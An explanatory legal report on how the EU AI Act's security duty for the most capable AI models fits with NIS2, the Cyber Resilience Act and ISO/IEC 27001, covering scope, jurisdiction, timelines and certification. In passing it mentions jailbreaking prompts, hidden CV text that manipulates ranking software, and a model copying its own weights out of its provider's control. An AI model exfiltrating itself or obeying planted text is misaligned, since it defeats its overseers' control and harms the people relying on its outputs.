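# How the EU AI Act's security duty for the most capable AI models fits with NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and ISO/IEC 27001

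## What is being protected, and how EU law uses standards and certificates

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable AI models to protect those models, and the physical infrastructure that holds them, against theft and intrusion. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which is voluntary, describes one way to meet that duty. Two other EU laws set security rules for some of these companies. The NIS2 directive covers organisations in listed sectors, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers hardware and software products. These companies may also hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security.

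A developer can easily end up with three or four sets of security paperwork, much of it about the same servers. Whether one set can replace another depends on what each rule protects and on the legal effect of a certificate in EU law. The same two things determine whether any of the paperwork would satisfy the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

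### What a thief gets

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts them until the model performs well, and the final values are called its weights (the Code's term is "parameters"). RAND, a US research organisation, defines weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. RAND calls them a developer's "crown jewels" because they are the product of its spending on data, computing power and research. Anyone who takes the weights can exploit that investment.

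Theft of a model's weights can lose the company its investment, and it puts the public at risk because the thief gets the model's capability without the provider's safeguards. Customers normally use a powerful model through the provider's servers, where the provider can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without those controls. The copy keeps its trained habit of refusing dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can train that habit away for far less than the model cost to build. The provider cannot recall the copy. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents and cyber offence among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. A provider's precautions against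 those risks do little once the model is running on machines the provider doesn't control.

Model weights are fairly self-contained. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. A company can gather its weights on secured servers, but not what its staff know. The two overlap somewhat, since a thief who has the weights can work out some of the techniques from them. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably protect its weights much more strongly than its techniques.

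In practice, there are several copies of a model's weights. The servers that handle customer requests need one, the research team will want one, and there may be backups. A law or certificate that covers one of the places where they are kept may not cover the others.

### Which models and which companies

The AI Act's security duty covers only "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to belong in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also decide that a model belongs there if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

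The experts who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter assumed that the duties would bind only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They warned that the threshold might soon cover too many models, citing estimates that hundreds would exceed it within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it or find another test. The threshold was still 10^25 when the amended text of the law took effect in July 2026. If the estimates hold and the threshold stays the same, the duty will reach companies with much smaller security teams than the drafters pictured, and those companies will have the most to gain from reusing work they have already done.

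Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that this definition covers providers inside and outside the EU, whether or not they charge for the model.

### Regulations and directives, organisations and products

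The AI Act and the CRA are regulations, so they apply to companies without a national law to put them into effect. The AI Act's closing formula, which Prighter's *Chapter 13 (Art. 102 — 113)* reproduces, makes it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A company in California can read its obligations in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

NIS2 works differently because it is a directive, which is an instruction to the member states to pass laws of their own by a deadline. The company's duties come from the national law, and a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass theirs, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). (The European Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies* page gives 18 October, the day from which the national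 rules had to apply.)

Ireland missed the deadline by more than two years. In July 2026 the Commission took it to the EU's Court of Justice, along with Spain, France and the Netherlands, and the court can impose daily fines until a country complies. On 2 December 2026, Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026) reported that the Irish cabinet had approved publication of a bill. The bill would have twelve sectoral authorities check compliance, led by the National Cyber Security Centre. For now, a company looking for its NIS2 duties in Irish law has only this bill to go on. This matters more for AI than for most industries because a US developer's European business may well run through an Irish subsidiary.

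The laws also differ in what they apply to. NIS2 puts duties on organisations, and the Law Society of Ireland describes it as setting cybersecurity standards for entities in 18 critical sectors. The CRA sets requirements for products. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that hardware and software on the EU market must meet mandatory security standards, and that the manufacturer stays responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout the product's operational life. Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* treats the two laws as complements. A company with a well-defended network can still ship an insecure app, and vice versa.

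The AI Act's security duty fits neither category very well. It falls on a company, the provider, but it covers the security of a particular model and the infrastructure around it. A good security programme across the whole organisation helps, but it doesn't show that the model's weights are secure. An inspector would learn even less from testing the product that customers download, because the weights of a commercial model usually never leave the provider's servers.

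### Standards, certificates and the presumption of conformity

Toy safety is a simple example of how EU law uses standards. The law requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to choke on. The measurements are in a separate standard, EN 71-1, published by the European standards body CEN. It describes a small cylinder about the size of a young child's throat. If a loose part of a rattle fits inside the cylinder, the rattle fails.

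EN 71-1 is a *standard*, a technical text that describes how to make or test something. A manufacturer can generally choose whether to follow a standard. A *certificate* is an outside body's statement that a particular thing meets a particular standard. A laboratory can issue one if the manufacturer sends in its rattle and the rattle passes.

EN 71-1 has legal weight because it is also a *harmonised standard*. The Commission requested it to give the toy law technical content, then published a reference to it in the Official Journal. That publication creates a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities must accept that a rattle meeting the standard also meets the legal requirement, unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may choose not to follow the standard, but toy law then requires it to have an independent body examine the toy.

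The presumption comes from meeting the harmonised standard, and the certificate is only evidence of that. A certificate for another standard may impress customers, and perhaps an inspector, but it does not shift the burden of proof. The presumption also covers only what the standard covers. A rattle that passes the cylinder test might still have lead in its paint, which a different part of EN 71 addresses.

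The CRA applies this system to software. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* notes that products will carry the CE marking, the sign on toys and kettles that a product complies with EU rules, and that some products particularly relevant to security may need to be assessed by an outside body before sale. The AI Act also has a CE marking, but the definitions in Osborne Clarke's text define both the marking and "conformity assessment" in terms of high-risk AI systems, a separate category for AI in sensitive uses, so a systemic-risk model gets no CE marking.

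ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard in the ordinary sense. The international bodies ISO and IEC publish it for organisations worldwide, and they did not write it to spell out what the AI Act requires. Accredited auditors certify organisations against it. Each certificate has a scope, the part of the organisation that the auditors examined, and the company has considerable freedom in choosing it.

The Code is a voluntary tool for meeting the Act's duties. It is not a harmonised standard, and auditors do not certify it. Thirteen independent experts drew it up with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for its purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code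 of Practice* page. A recital in the Code's Safety and Security chapter, available on the Future of Life Institute's page, accepts that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards to the extent they cover" the chapter. This wording does not mention certificates, and somebody still has to work out how much of the chapter any given standard covers.

### An example company

Suppose a US developer has 800 staff and a subsidiary in Ireland. It sells businesses access to its current model through a programming interface, which lets their software send requests to the model, and it offers the public a desktop and phone app. The current model took more than 10^25 operations to train and came onto the EU market after August 2025. A second, more capable model is finished but unreleased. The company stores the weights of both models in a leased data centre. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate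 covers only the customer-facing service.

The AI Act binds the developer directly as a provider, whether or not it is American. It is less clear whether NIS2 applies, which depends on the company's size, its services and its Irish subsidiary. The app is the part most likely to fall under the CRA. Because the company leases its data centre, someone else probably controls the doors and the guards, which complicates any duty to protect physical infrastructure.

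An unreleased model is probably the one a thief would most want, but its position under the AI Act is awkward. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains, and under the Code's first recital they are expected to manage risks during development as well as after release.

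There is nothing wrong with the certificate. The customer-facing service needs a copy of the current model's weights to run, so the auditors may well have looked at the machines that hold that copy. They had no reason to look at the research machines or the unreleased model. The certificate is useful to a business customer who wants to know whether its data is safe with the company, but the AI Office would be asking about the weights, and the certificate does not cover most copies of them.

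### When each rule applies

An EU law can enter into force well before its duties apply, and those duties can apply before anyone can punish a breach. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for model providers began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* shows that the article on fines for those providers took effect a year after that. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* describes a transitional rule that gives models already on sale before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

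The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the new law gave businesses more time to meet the rules on high-risk systems. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

The CRA also takes effect in stages. Its reporting duty came first, on the date given on the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, and most of its product requirements follow fifteen months later. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the Code was published in July 2025 and went through a formal adoption step on 1 August, the day before the AI Act's duties for model providers began.

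| Date | What began or will begin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | European Commission |
| 18 October 2024 | National NIS2 laws due to apply, including incident reporting (Ireland: still a bill in December 2026) | European Commission |
| 10 December 2024 | CRA enters into force | NCSC Ireland |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code published | European Commission |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for providers of general-purpose models, including security and serious-incident reporting for systemic-risk models | European Commission |
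| 2 August 2026 | AI Office can enforce those duties | European Commission |
| 11 September 2026 | CRA duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | European Commission |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models on the market before 2 August 2025 to comply with the AI Act | Eduverse |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems in listed uses | European Commission |
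| 11 December 2027 | Main CRA duties, including the product security requirements | Cyber Exchange |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | European Commission |

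## The NIS2 Directive of 2022: when network-security law binds an AI developer

The EU adopted NIS2 on 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The official text, *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), mentions artificial intelligence as a tool that defenders might use to detect attacks, but it has no category for companies that develop AI models. NIS2 therefore binds a developer only if the developer also does something the law lists, and it is hard to determine whether a company that sells access to a model does.

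### The scope test

Under Article 2, NIS2 applies to a company that is of a type listed in Annex I or II of the directive, is at least medium-sized, and provides services or carries out activities in the EU. Annex I covers eleven "sectors of high criticality", including energy, banking, health and digital infrastructure. Annex II adds seven more sectors, including postal services, food, digital providers and research. Within each sector, the annexes list particular types of organisation, so a digital company meets the first condition only if it is one of those types, such as a cloud computing provider or a search engine.

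The size threshold comes from a 2003 Commission recommendation, under which a company stops being small at 50 staff and stops being medium-sized at 250. High turnover together with a large balance sheet can have the same effect. Staff at parent and sister companies usually count too, although recital 16 lets member states relax this for a company whose systems and services are independent of its group. Recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law, help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties themselves.

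A company of a type listed in Annex I is an "essential entity" if it is larger than medium-sized. Most other covered companies are "important entities". Both have the same security duties, but authorities can inspect essential entities routinely, while they act against an important entity only after seeing some sign that it isn't complying. In NCSC Ireland's table, large cloud and data centre providers are essential, medium-sized ones are important, and small ones are normally out of scope.

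Member states can bring smaller companies under NIS2 in a few cases, for instance where an outage "could induce a significant systemic risk". The AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but in NIS2 it means the knock-on effects of a service failing. This exception applies only to the types of organisation listed in the annexes, so a government can't use it to bring in an AI developer that the annexes leave out.

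### Is access to a model a cloud service?

NIS2 is most likely to cover an AI developer as a cloud computing provider, a category listed in Annex I. Article 6 defines a cloud computing service as a digital service that gives customers "on-demand administration and broad remote access" to shareable computing resources. These resources must form a pool that is "scalable and elastic", and they can be in one location or several. Recital 33 explains each term, and most of them fit a model that a developer sells through a programming interface.

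| Part of the definition | Explanation in recital 33 | Access to a model through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Computing resources | Servers, storage and networks, but also software, applications and services | Fits, if the model counts as software or a service |
| On-demand administration | For example, customers obtain server time or storage themselves, without the provider's staff | Doubtful: customers sign up and send requests unaided, but manage no machines |
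| Broad remote access | Access over a network from phones, laptops and other devices | Fits |
| Scalable and elastic pool | The provider assigns and releases resources as demand changes | Fits: the provider uses more servers when traffic grows |
| Shareable | Many users share the same equipment, with separate processing for each | Fits: the same chips handle many customers' requests |

The best argument for treating model access as cloud computing is that recital 33 lists software as a service as a form of it. A customer who pays to use a model on someone else's servers seems to be buying software as a service. Recital 34 also anticipates new kinds of cloud service. The argument gets stronger the more related services the developer sells, such as storage for customers' files, machines on which the model can run code, or reserved capacity by the hour.

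The argument against treating a model interface as a cloud service rests mostly on the word "administration". A customer can't choose a server or install anything on it. The customer sends text and gets text back, while the developer manages the computing. The annexes also list search engines, online marketplaces and social networks separately, though all of them run on shared, elastic pools of servers. If every online service were a cloud service, those entries would be largely redundant. Writing for the law firm Gowling WLG in 2021, Jocelyn Paulley described the cloud definition in the proposed directive as narrow.

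The ordinary meaning of "cloud" doesn't help much in deciding what legally counts as a cloud service. BvD's *When is a cloud also legally a cloud?* warns that the familiar idea of the cloud as flexible outsourced computing may need to change now that EU law has its own definition. *OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS*, a LessWrong post by a self-described non-lawyer, considers the question mainly under the British version of the older rules that NIS2 replaced. It says that Anthropic's programming interface "might be" a cloud service and notes that the UK regulator had accepted some software and platform services as cloud services.

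The case for inclusion looks stronger, because the mention of software as a service counts against the narrow reading. But a developer can't be sure until a court or a supervisor decides. The question hardly matters for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, since they sell conventional cloud services anyway.

### Other ways in

A chatbot that searches the web may be an online search engine, one of the types of entity listed in Annex II of NIS2. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The designation has no direct effect under NIS2, but the two laws define a search engine in very similar words, and it would be awkward for OpenAI to accept that ChatGPT is one under the first law and deny it under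 the second. NIS2 doesn't have the 45 million monthly EU users threshold that the Digital Services Act sets for its top tier, so a much less popular chatbot could qualify if the company behind it is big enough. Under NIS2, a search engine is normally only an important entity, however large its owner.

A developer that runs a data centre is not necessarily a data centre provider under NIS2, because Recital 35 excludes in-house data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes. Even an enormous training site would be excluded unless the developer sold space in it to others. If a developer rents space, the landlord is the data centre provider.

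A managed service provider installs, runs or maintains other organisations' systems, either on site or remotely. A developer that only answers requests through an interface does not do this. But developers now also sell AI agents that work inside customers' systems, and an agent that patches a company's servers every night is doing a managed service provider's job. Whether the developer is providing that service, or only a tool that the customer uses to do the work, probably depends on the contract and on who supervises the agent.

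Annex II includes research organisations, which Article 6 defines as entities whose "primary goal" is applied research or experimental development for commercial use, excluding educational institutions. This definition fits a frontier AI lab fairly well, especially one that spends far more on research than it earns from customers, and it could even cover a lab with nothing on sale. But a company with a large commercial service arguably has selling that service as its primary goal, since otherwise much of the software industry would count as research organisations. This argument is weaker for labs that sell less.

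### Which country's law applies

NIS2 can apply to a US company even if it has no office in Europe. For cloud providers, data centre providers, managed service providers and search engines, Article 26 gives jurisdiction to the one member state where the company has its "main establishment". This is the state where the company mostly makes its cybersecurity decisions. If it makes them outside the EU, the main establishment is in the state where it carries out its security operations or, failing that, the member state where it has the most employees. Jurisdiction doesn't depend on where the servers are or whether the European office is a branch or a subsidiary.

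A company of these types with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in one of the member states where it offers its services, and then comes under that state's jurisdiction. If it appoints nobody, any member state where it provides services can take legal action against it. Taking orders in a European language or currency, or mentioning European customers, might count as offering services in the EU, but having a website that Europeans can open is not enough.

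This rule doesn't apply to research organisations. They fall under the jurisdiction of the state where they are established, and they have no duty to appoint a representative. A California lab with no European establishment would therefore have no obvious supervisor if NIS2 covered it only as a research organisation.

The choice of country matters a great deal at the end of 2026, because some countries have their NIS2 laws in place and others don't. Portugal published its law on 4 December 2025, and it took effect on 3 April 2026 (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026, *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation*). Denmark also has a law, and the definition of a cloud service on the Danish Agency for Digital Government's site closely follows the EU's. Ireland still has only a bill. Member states may also adopt stricter rules than the directive's, since Article 5 sets only a minimum. In January 2026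 the European Commission proposed amendments that would simplify the rules on jurisdiction, among other things.

### What a covered company has to do

Under Article 20, a company's management must approve its security measures, oversee them and take training in cybersecurity. Managers can be liable if the company breaks the rules on those measures. If an essential entity keeps ignoring orders, authorities can, as a last resort, seek a temporary ban on its chief executive. The directive does not require member states to make managers liable to outsiders who suffer damage, although a national law might do so.

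Article 21(2) sets out ten groups of measures that every covered company must have:

- policies on risk analysis and the security of its systems
- incident handling
- backups, disaster recovery and crisis management
- security in its dealings with suppliers and service providers
- secure purchasing, development and maintenance of systems, including the handling of vulnerabilities
- ways to check whether the measures work
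- basic cyber hygiene and training
- policies on cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption
- staff security, access control and asset management
- multi-factor or continuous authentication and secure communications, where appropriate

Companies must also report significant incidents to national authorities. Their security measures must protect both systems and their physical surroundings from threats, and recital 79 lists theft, fire, flood and unauthorised physical access as examples.

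None of this mentions model weights, but the definitions are wide enough to include them. Security in NIS2 includes the confidentiality of stored data, and a file of weights is stored data. Copying the file without permission is an "incident" under Article 6, even if every service keeps running. Under Recital 88, which comes closest to an AI developer's situation, companies should address risks from their dealings with others, including industrial espionage and threats to trade secrets, and take particular care when they work with universities and research institutes.

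The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets more detailed rules for cloud providers, data centre providers, managed service providers and search engines. It entered into force on 7 November 2024, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Implementing Regulation Developing NIS2 Rules for Certain Digital Service Providers*. Its annex sets technical requirements for all ten groups, as the copy of Article 2 in Springlex's *Cybersecurity measures and significant incidents for relevant entities* (2024) shows. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has published a guide to putting these requirements into practice. Luxembourg's regulator, ILR, recommends the guide to companies in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 of 17 October 2024*.

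Under the rulebook, a developer that counts as a cloud provider must meet detailed requirements that are the same across the EU, while one that counts only as a research organisation is subject to the ten general headings and whatever its national law adds. The rulebook is in force in Ireland, but the national duties whose details it fills in don't exist there yet.

NIS2 can also affect a developer outside its scope. A hospital or an electricity company that buys access to a model must manage the risks from its suppliers, and recital 85 encourages it to put security terms in its contracts. Such a customer may well ask the developer for evidence of good security, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

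### Training clusters and unreleased models

If a developer is covered because its interface is a cloud service, its duties probably extend beyond the servers behind that interface. Article 21(1) requires companies to manage risks to the systems they use "for their operations or for the provision of their services", and training new models is surely one of an AI developer's operations. Recital 83 supports this reading, because it refers to the systems that companies use "in their activities", mostly private ones, whether the company's own staff or a contractor looks after them.

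Under this wording, the developer must secure its training clusters and the weights of unreleased models, even though customers never use them. NIS2 may therefore apply to unreleased weights more directly than the AI Act does, because the AI Act has an exclusion for research.

Article 21 has no exception for machines that customers don't use, but a developer could reasonably argue that its research falls outside the directive. The directive is mainly meant to keep important services running, and a theft from a research cluster interrupts none of them. Recital 21 also acknowledges that a company may carry out some activities inside the directive's scope and others outside it, and suggests that the Commission could give guidance on what is proportionate for companies with complex business models. The developer's argument is stronger on how much security the research machines need than on whether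 the law covers them.

The company's legal structure may matter more. Duties under NIS2 fall on an "entity", which means a single legal person, such as one company within a group. If the US parent sells the service to Europeans directly, its training cluster belongs to the covered entity. If an Irish subsidiary signs the contracts and provides the service, the parent looks more like the subsidiary's supplier. The subsidiary would still have to consider the parent's security practices, but that would constrain how the parent secures its research machines much less than a direct duty to protect them.

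### How much security, and what a certificate is worth

The measures must be "appropriate and proportionate". A company must reach a level of security that suits its risks, taking into account the state of the art, any relevant European and international standards, and the cost of implementation. It must also consider its size, its exposure to risk, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their effects on society and the economy.

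This test is flexible enough that an AI developer could use it to argue for either more or less security. Losing a dangerous model to attackers would have severe effects on society, which argues for spending heavily on protecting its weights. But the highest levels of protection are expensive, and a company with 800 staff can say that it shouldn't have to pay for the defences of a much larger one. Article 21 doesn't specify which attackers a company must be able to keep out, so a supervisor who wanted protection against a foreign intelligence service would have to argue for it from the general wording.

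Recital 79 of NIS2 cites the ISO/IEC 27000 series, which includes ISO/IEC 27001, as an example of the standards that security measures should follow. Article 25 requires member states to encourage the use of European and international standards. Neither provision creates a presumption that an organisation following these standards complies with the directive.

Article 24 gives a firmer role to a different kind of certificate. Member states may require companies to use products, services or processes certified under European cybersecurity schemes, which the EU adopts under its 2019 Cybersecurity Act. The Commission can require whole categories of companies to obtain such a certificate where it finds that security is too weak. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is not one of these. It might still help a company facing enforcement, because Article 32 requires authorities choosing an enforcement measure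 to consider any "approved certification mechanisms" the company follows, though it doesn't specify which mechanisms count.

To avoid duplicate work, Article 4 of NIS2 lifts the directive's security duties where an EU law for a particular sector imposes duties "at least equivalent in effect". Recital 28 treats the EU's digital resilience law for banks and other financial firms as such a law. The AI Act's security duty probably does not qualify, because it protects a model and the infrastructure around it, while NIS2 covers all the systems a company uses. A developer subject to both laws will therefore probably have to comply with each.

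### How a pulp mill prepared

There is little evidence about what companies do with these rules. The November 2026 case study by Galvão and colleagues comes from an industry far from AI. Two of the researchers work at the University of Coimbra and the third at Altri, a Portuguese producer of cellulose fibre. They worked with the IT department of Altri's main mill, Celbi, and used the text of the directive because Portugal had no NIS2 law at the time.

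They began by summarising all 144 recitals and indexing the chapters. They then considered where the mill might fit in the scope rules. Celbi chose to plan for the stricter case, in which it would be an essential entity, and they left its formal classification aside. They searched the directive for words such as "entity", read it in full to catch what the search had missed, and sorted the relevant passages into six groups, producing a map of 29 recitals and 18 references to articles. They compared this map with the mill's existing practices, in one-hour group interviews and with its cybersecurity team, and found ten areas that needed work, of which only secure software development had high priority. Finally, they wrote 13 guidance documents on subjects such as supplier risk, staff awareness and incident reporting.

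The work took a lot of reading and produced a modest amount of guidance. The researchers collected no figures on security before and after, so the study does not show whether the mill became harder to attack. It also covers a single site that gave them unusually good access. Galvão and colleagues mention de Wit's study of two Belgian medical-supply manufacturers, which scored better on carrying out security measures than on documenting them. This suggests that paperwork can also understate a company's security.

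How Celbi set its priorities is more informative for AI. The researchers favoured likely legal requirements and areas that the company had neglected, and they dropped encrypted communications because another internal project already covered it. AI developers that followed the same steps would produce lists that differed from Celbi's and from each other's. If a company tells the AI Office that it has implemented NIS2, the AI Office learns that the company has gone through a process like this one, but would still have to ask what the company decided about the model weights.

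### The example company

The US developer with 800 staff and an Irish subsidiary is well over the size threshold, at least if staff are counted across the group. Its interface for businesses is probably a cloud service, which would make the company an essential entity. If its app searches the web, the company may also be a search engine provider, but that alone would make it only an important entity. It is not a data centre provider, because it leases its data centre, and nothing it sells makes it a managed service provider. The research entry is unlikely to apply, because the research happens in the US and the company runs a business selling access to its model.

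The company makes its security decisions in California. If it also runs its security operations there, its main establishment is in the EU country where it has the most employees, which is Ireland. Only Ireland then has jurisdiction over it, and Ireland has no NIS2 law yet. The company can't choose to come under Portugal's law instead.

The bill will presumably pass, and the company would be wise to plan for the stricter case, as Celbi did. Its board would approve the measures, and its security staff would work through the Implementing Regulation's annex. Its ISO/IEC 27001 work should help considerably with the customer-facing service. The research machines and the unreleased model need a separate effort, because Article 21 probably applies to them and they have never been covered by the certificate. The company should also settle which of its legal entities provides the service to Europeans,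 since that may determine whether a supervisor has direct authority over the research machines.

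## The AI Act of 2024: the security duty for models and the rules on recognition

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers an AI developer because of the model itself, whereas NIS2 covers the developer only because of something else it does, such as selling a cloud service. Article 55(1) requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model. The last duty, point (d), is a single clause requiring providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page.

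The Act doesn't define "adequate". Article 55 doesn't specify which attackers the protection must withstand. Unlike NIS2, it lists no minimum measures and doesn't mention cost. A small provider could still appeal to proportionality, a general principle of EU law, but would have less text to cite than under NIS2.

### What recital 115 adds

Recital 115 comes closest to explaining the duty. The AI Office can use it to interpret the duty, but it adds no new ones. According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, protection should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. Providers could achieve this by securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". The recital suggests security procedures and policies, established technical solutions, and controls on digital and physical access.

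This list covers much more than break-ins. It includes an employee copying the weights to a public folder by mistake, which is a leak, or deliberately posting them online without permission, which is an unauthorised release. "Circumvention of safety measures" is less clear. It might mean an intruder switching off the filters on the provider's servers, which any security team would see as its responsibility. It might also include a customer who, without breaking into anything, writes prompts that get the model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. On that wider reading, part of the security duty concerns how the model behaves, which an ordinary security audit is unlikely to examine.

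The recital links protection to the systemic risks of "malicious use or attacks". So the duty exists because of the danger to the public, and protection should presumably rise with the model's capabilities, even if a theft would cost the company little.

Recital 115 also says that protection should run "along the entire model lifecycle", which matters for unreleased models. The Act's exclusion for research before release also appears in its definition of a general-purpose model, so on a strict reading Article 55 doesn't protect a finished model until its release, and it could be stolen before then. But a model's lifecycle would normally include the time before release, and Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development.

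The words "if appropriate" complicate this because they come between "physical infrastructure" and "along the entire model lifecycle" and could qualify either. Article 55 requires protection of the infrastructure without that condition, and a recital can't remove a duty that the article imposes, so the words more likely qualify the lifecycle. The AI Office would have decent grounds for asking about unreleased weights, but a provider could contest those grounds.

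The duty applies whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a larger system or product (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 114*). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the duty began to apply, add that a company must also comply if it modifies a systemic-risk model so much that it becomes the provider of the new version. The Act's exemptions for open-source releases don't apply to systemic-risk models. Protecting the weights seems to mean little once anyone can download them, so for open-source models the duty presumably matters most before release.

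The guidelines also count "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters" as a serious security breach. This includes a model copying its own weights to somewhere outside the provider's control, so a breach can occur without a human attacker.

### Three ways to show compliance

Article 55(2) gives a provider three ways to show that its security is adequate:

- It can rely on a code of practice until the EU publishes a harmonised standard.
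- It can comply with a harmonised standard, which creates a presumption of conformity as far as the standard covers the duty.
- It can "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

The guidelines describe signing the Code as a straightforward way to show compliance. The Commission will then focus on whether the provider keeps the Code's commitments, and may take those commitments into account to reduce a fine. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for that chapter, so one that opts out of the Safety and Security chapter has to prove its security some other way.

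The Code does not create a presumption of conformity, and the European Commission describes it as a temporary tool until harmonised standards are ready. In principle, the AI Office could find that a provider had breached Article 55 despite following every measure in the Code. Such a finding would be awkward for the Commission, which has confirmed that the Code is adequate, so the risk to signatories is probably small in practice.

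No harmonised standard for models exists yet. The Commission has put off standards for general-purpose models to test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

A provider that doesn't sign the Code has to show that it complies by other means. Under the Commission's guidelines, it must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it works. The AI Office is therefore likely to use the Code to assess even a provider that hasn't signed it.

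### What Articles 40 and 41 offer

Article 40, the Act's general rule on harmonised standards, covers models as well as high-risk systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 40* page, a model that conforms to a standard, or to part of one, is presumed to comply with a duty to the extent that the standard or part covers it. A standard on access control could therefore establish this presumption for access control but not for the rest of the provider's security. The Commission must ask the European standards bodies for standards that cover all the requirements for high-risk systems, but it must request standards for the duties on models only "as applicable", which seems to give it more room to delay that request.

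Article 41 lets the Commission write its own technical rules, known as common specifications, and conforming to them creates the same presumption. But according to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the Commission must first have requested a standard. It can then write common specifications if the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline or produce something unsuitable, provided no suitable standard is on its way. Until the Commission requests a standard for models, it can't use Article 41 for them.

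Common specifications would be harder to depart from than the Code. A provider that did so would have to justify its own solution as "at least equivalent", whereas Article 55(2) requires only "adequate" alternatives. A company with an unusual approach to security therefore has somewhat more freedom now than it would under common specifications.

### Certificates and high-risk systems

Article 15 sets a separate security requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. It requires a system to resist outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. An attacker might tamper with the training data, or an applicant might hide text in a CV that makes the software rank it first. Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the approach as "cybersecurity by design", because companies must consider security while they design, develop and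 manufacture the product.

Article 15's requirement overlaps with Article 55(1)(d), since an attack on a system can also expose the model inside it. But Article 15 is mainly about whether a system keeps working properly under attack. A recruitment tool could pass every such test while someone copied the underlying model from a research server.

For these systems, the Act does give legal effect to some certificates. Article 42(2), on the European Commission's *Article 42* page, covers certificates and statements of conformity issued under the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act. If the Official Journal has published a reference to the scheme, a system with either document is presumed to meet Article 15, as far as the document covers that article's requirements. In a 2021 presentation to the Council, the European Commission said the rule would link the AI Act to existing security law and spare providers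 duplicate procedures.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't qualify even under this rule. The rule may also need rewriting before anyone uses it much, because Article 15 won't apply to any high-risk system before December 2027, and in January 2026 the European Commission proposed to repeal and replace the Cybersecurity Act, as the title of its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) shows.

Article 42 does not mention general-purpose models. A provider would not benefit indirectly by building its model into a high-risk system and having that system certified, because the presumption concerns only Article 15, and the duty to protect the model applies wherever the provider puts it.

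| Basis for recognition | Security of high-risk systems (Article 15) | Security of systemic-risk models (Article 55(1)(d)) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | Presumption | Presumption, once a standard exists |
| Common specifications (Article 41) | Presumption | Presumption, if the Commission adopts any |
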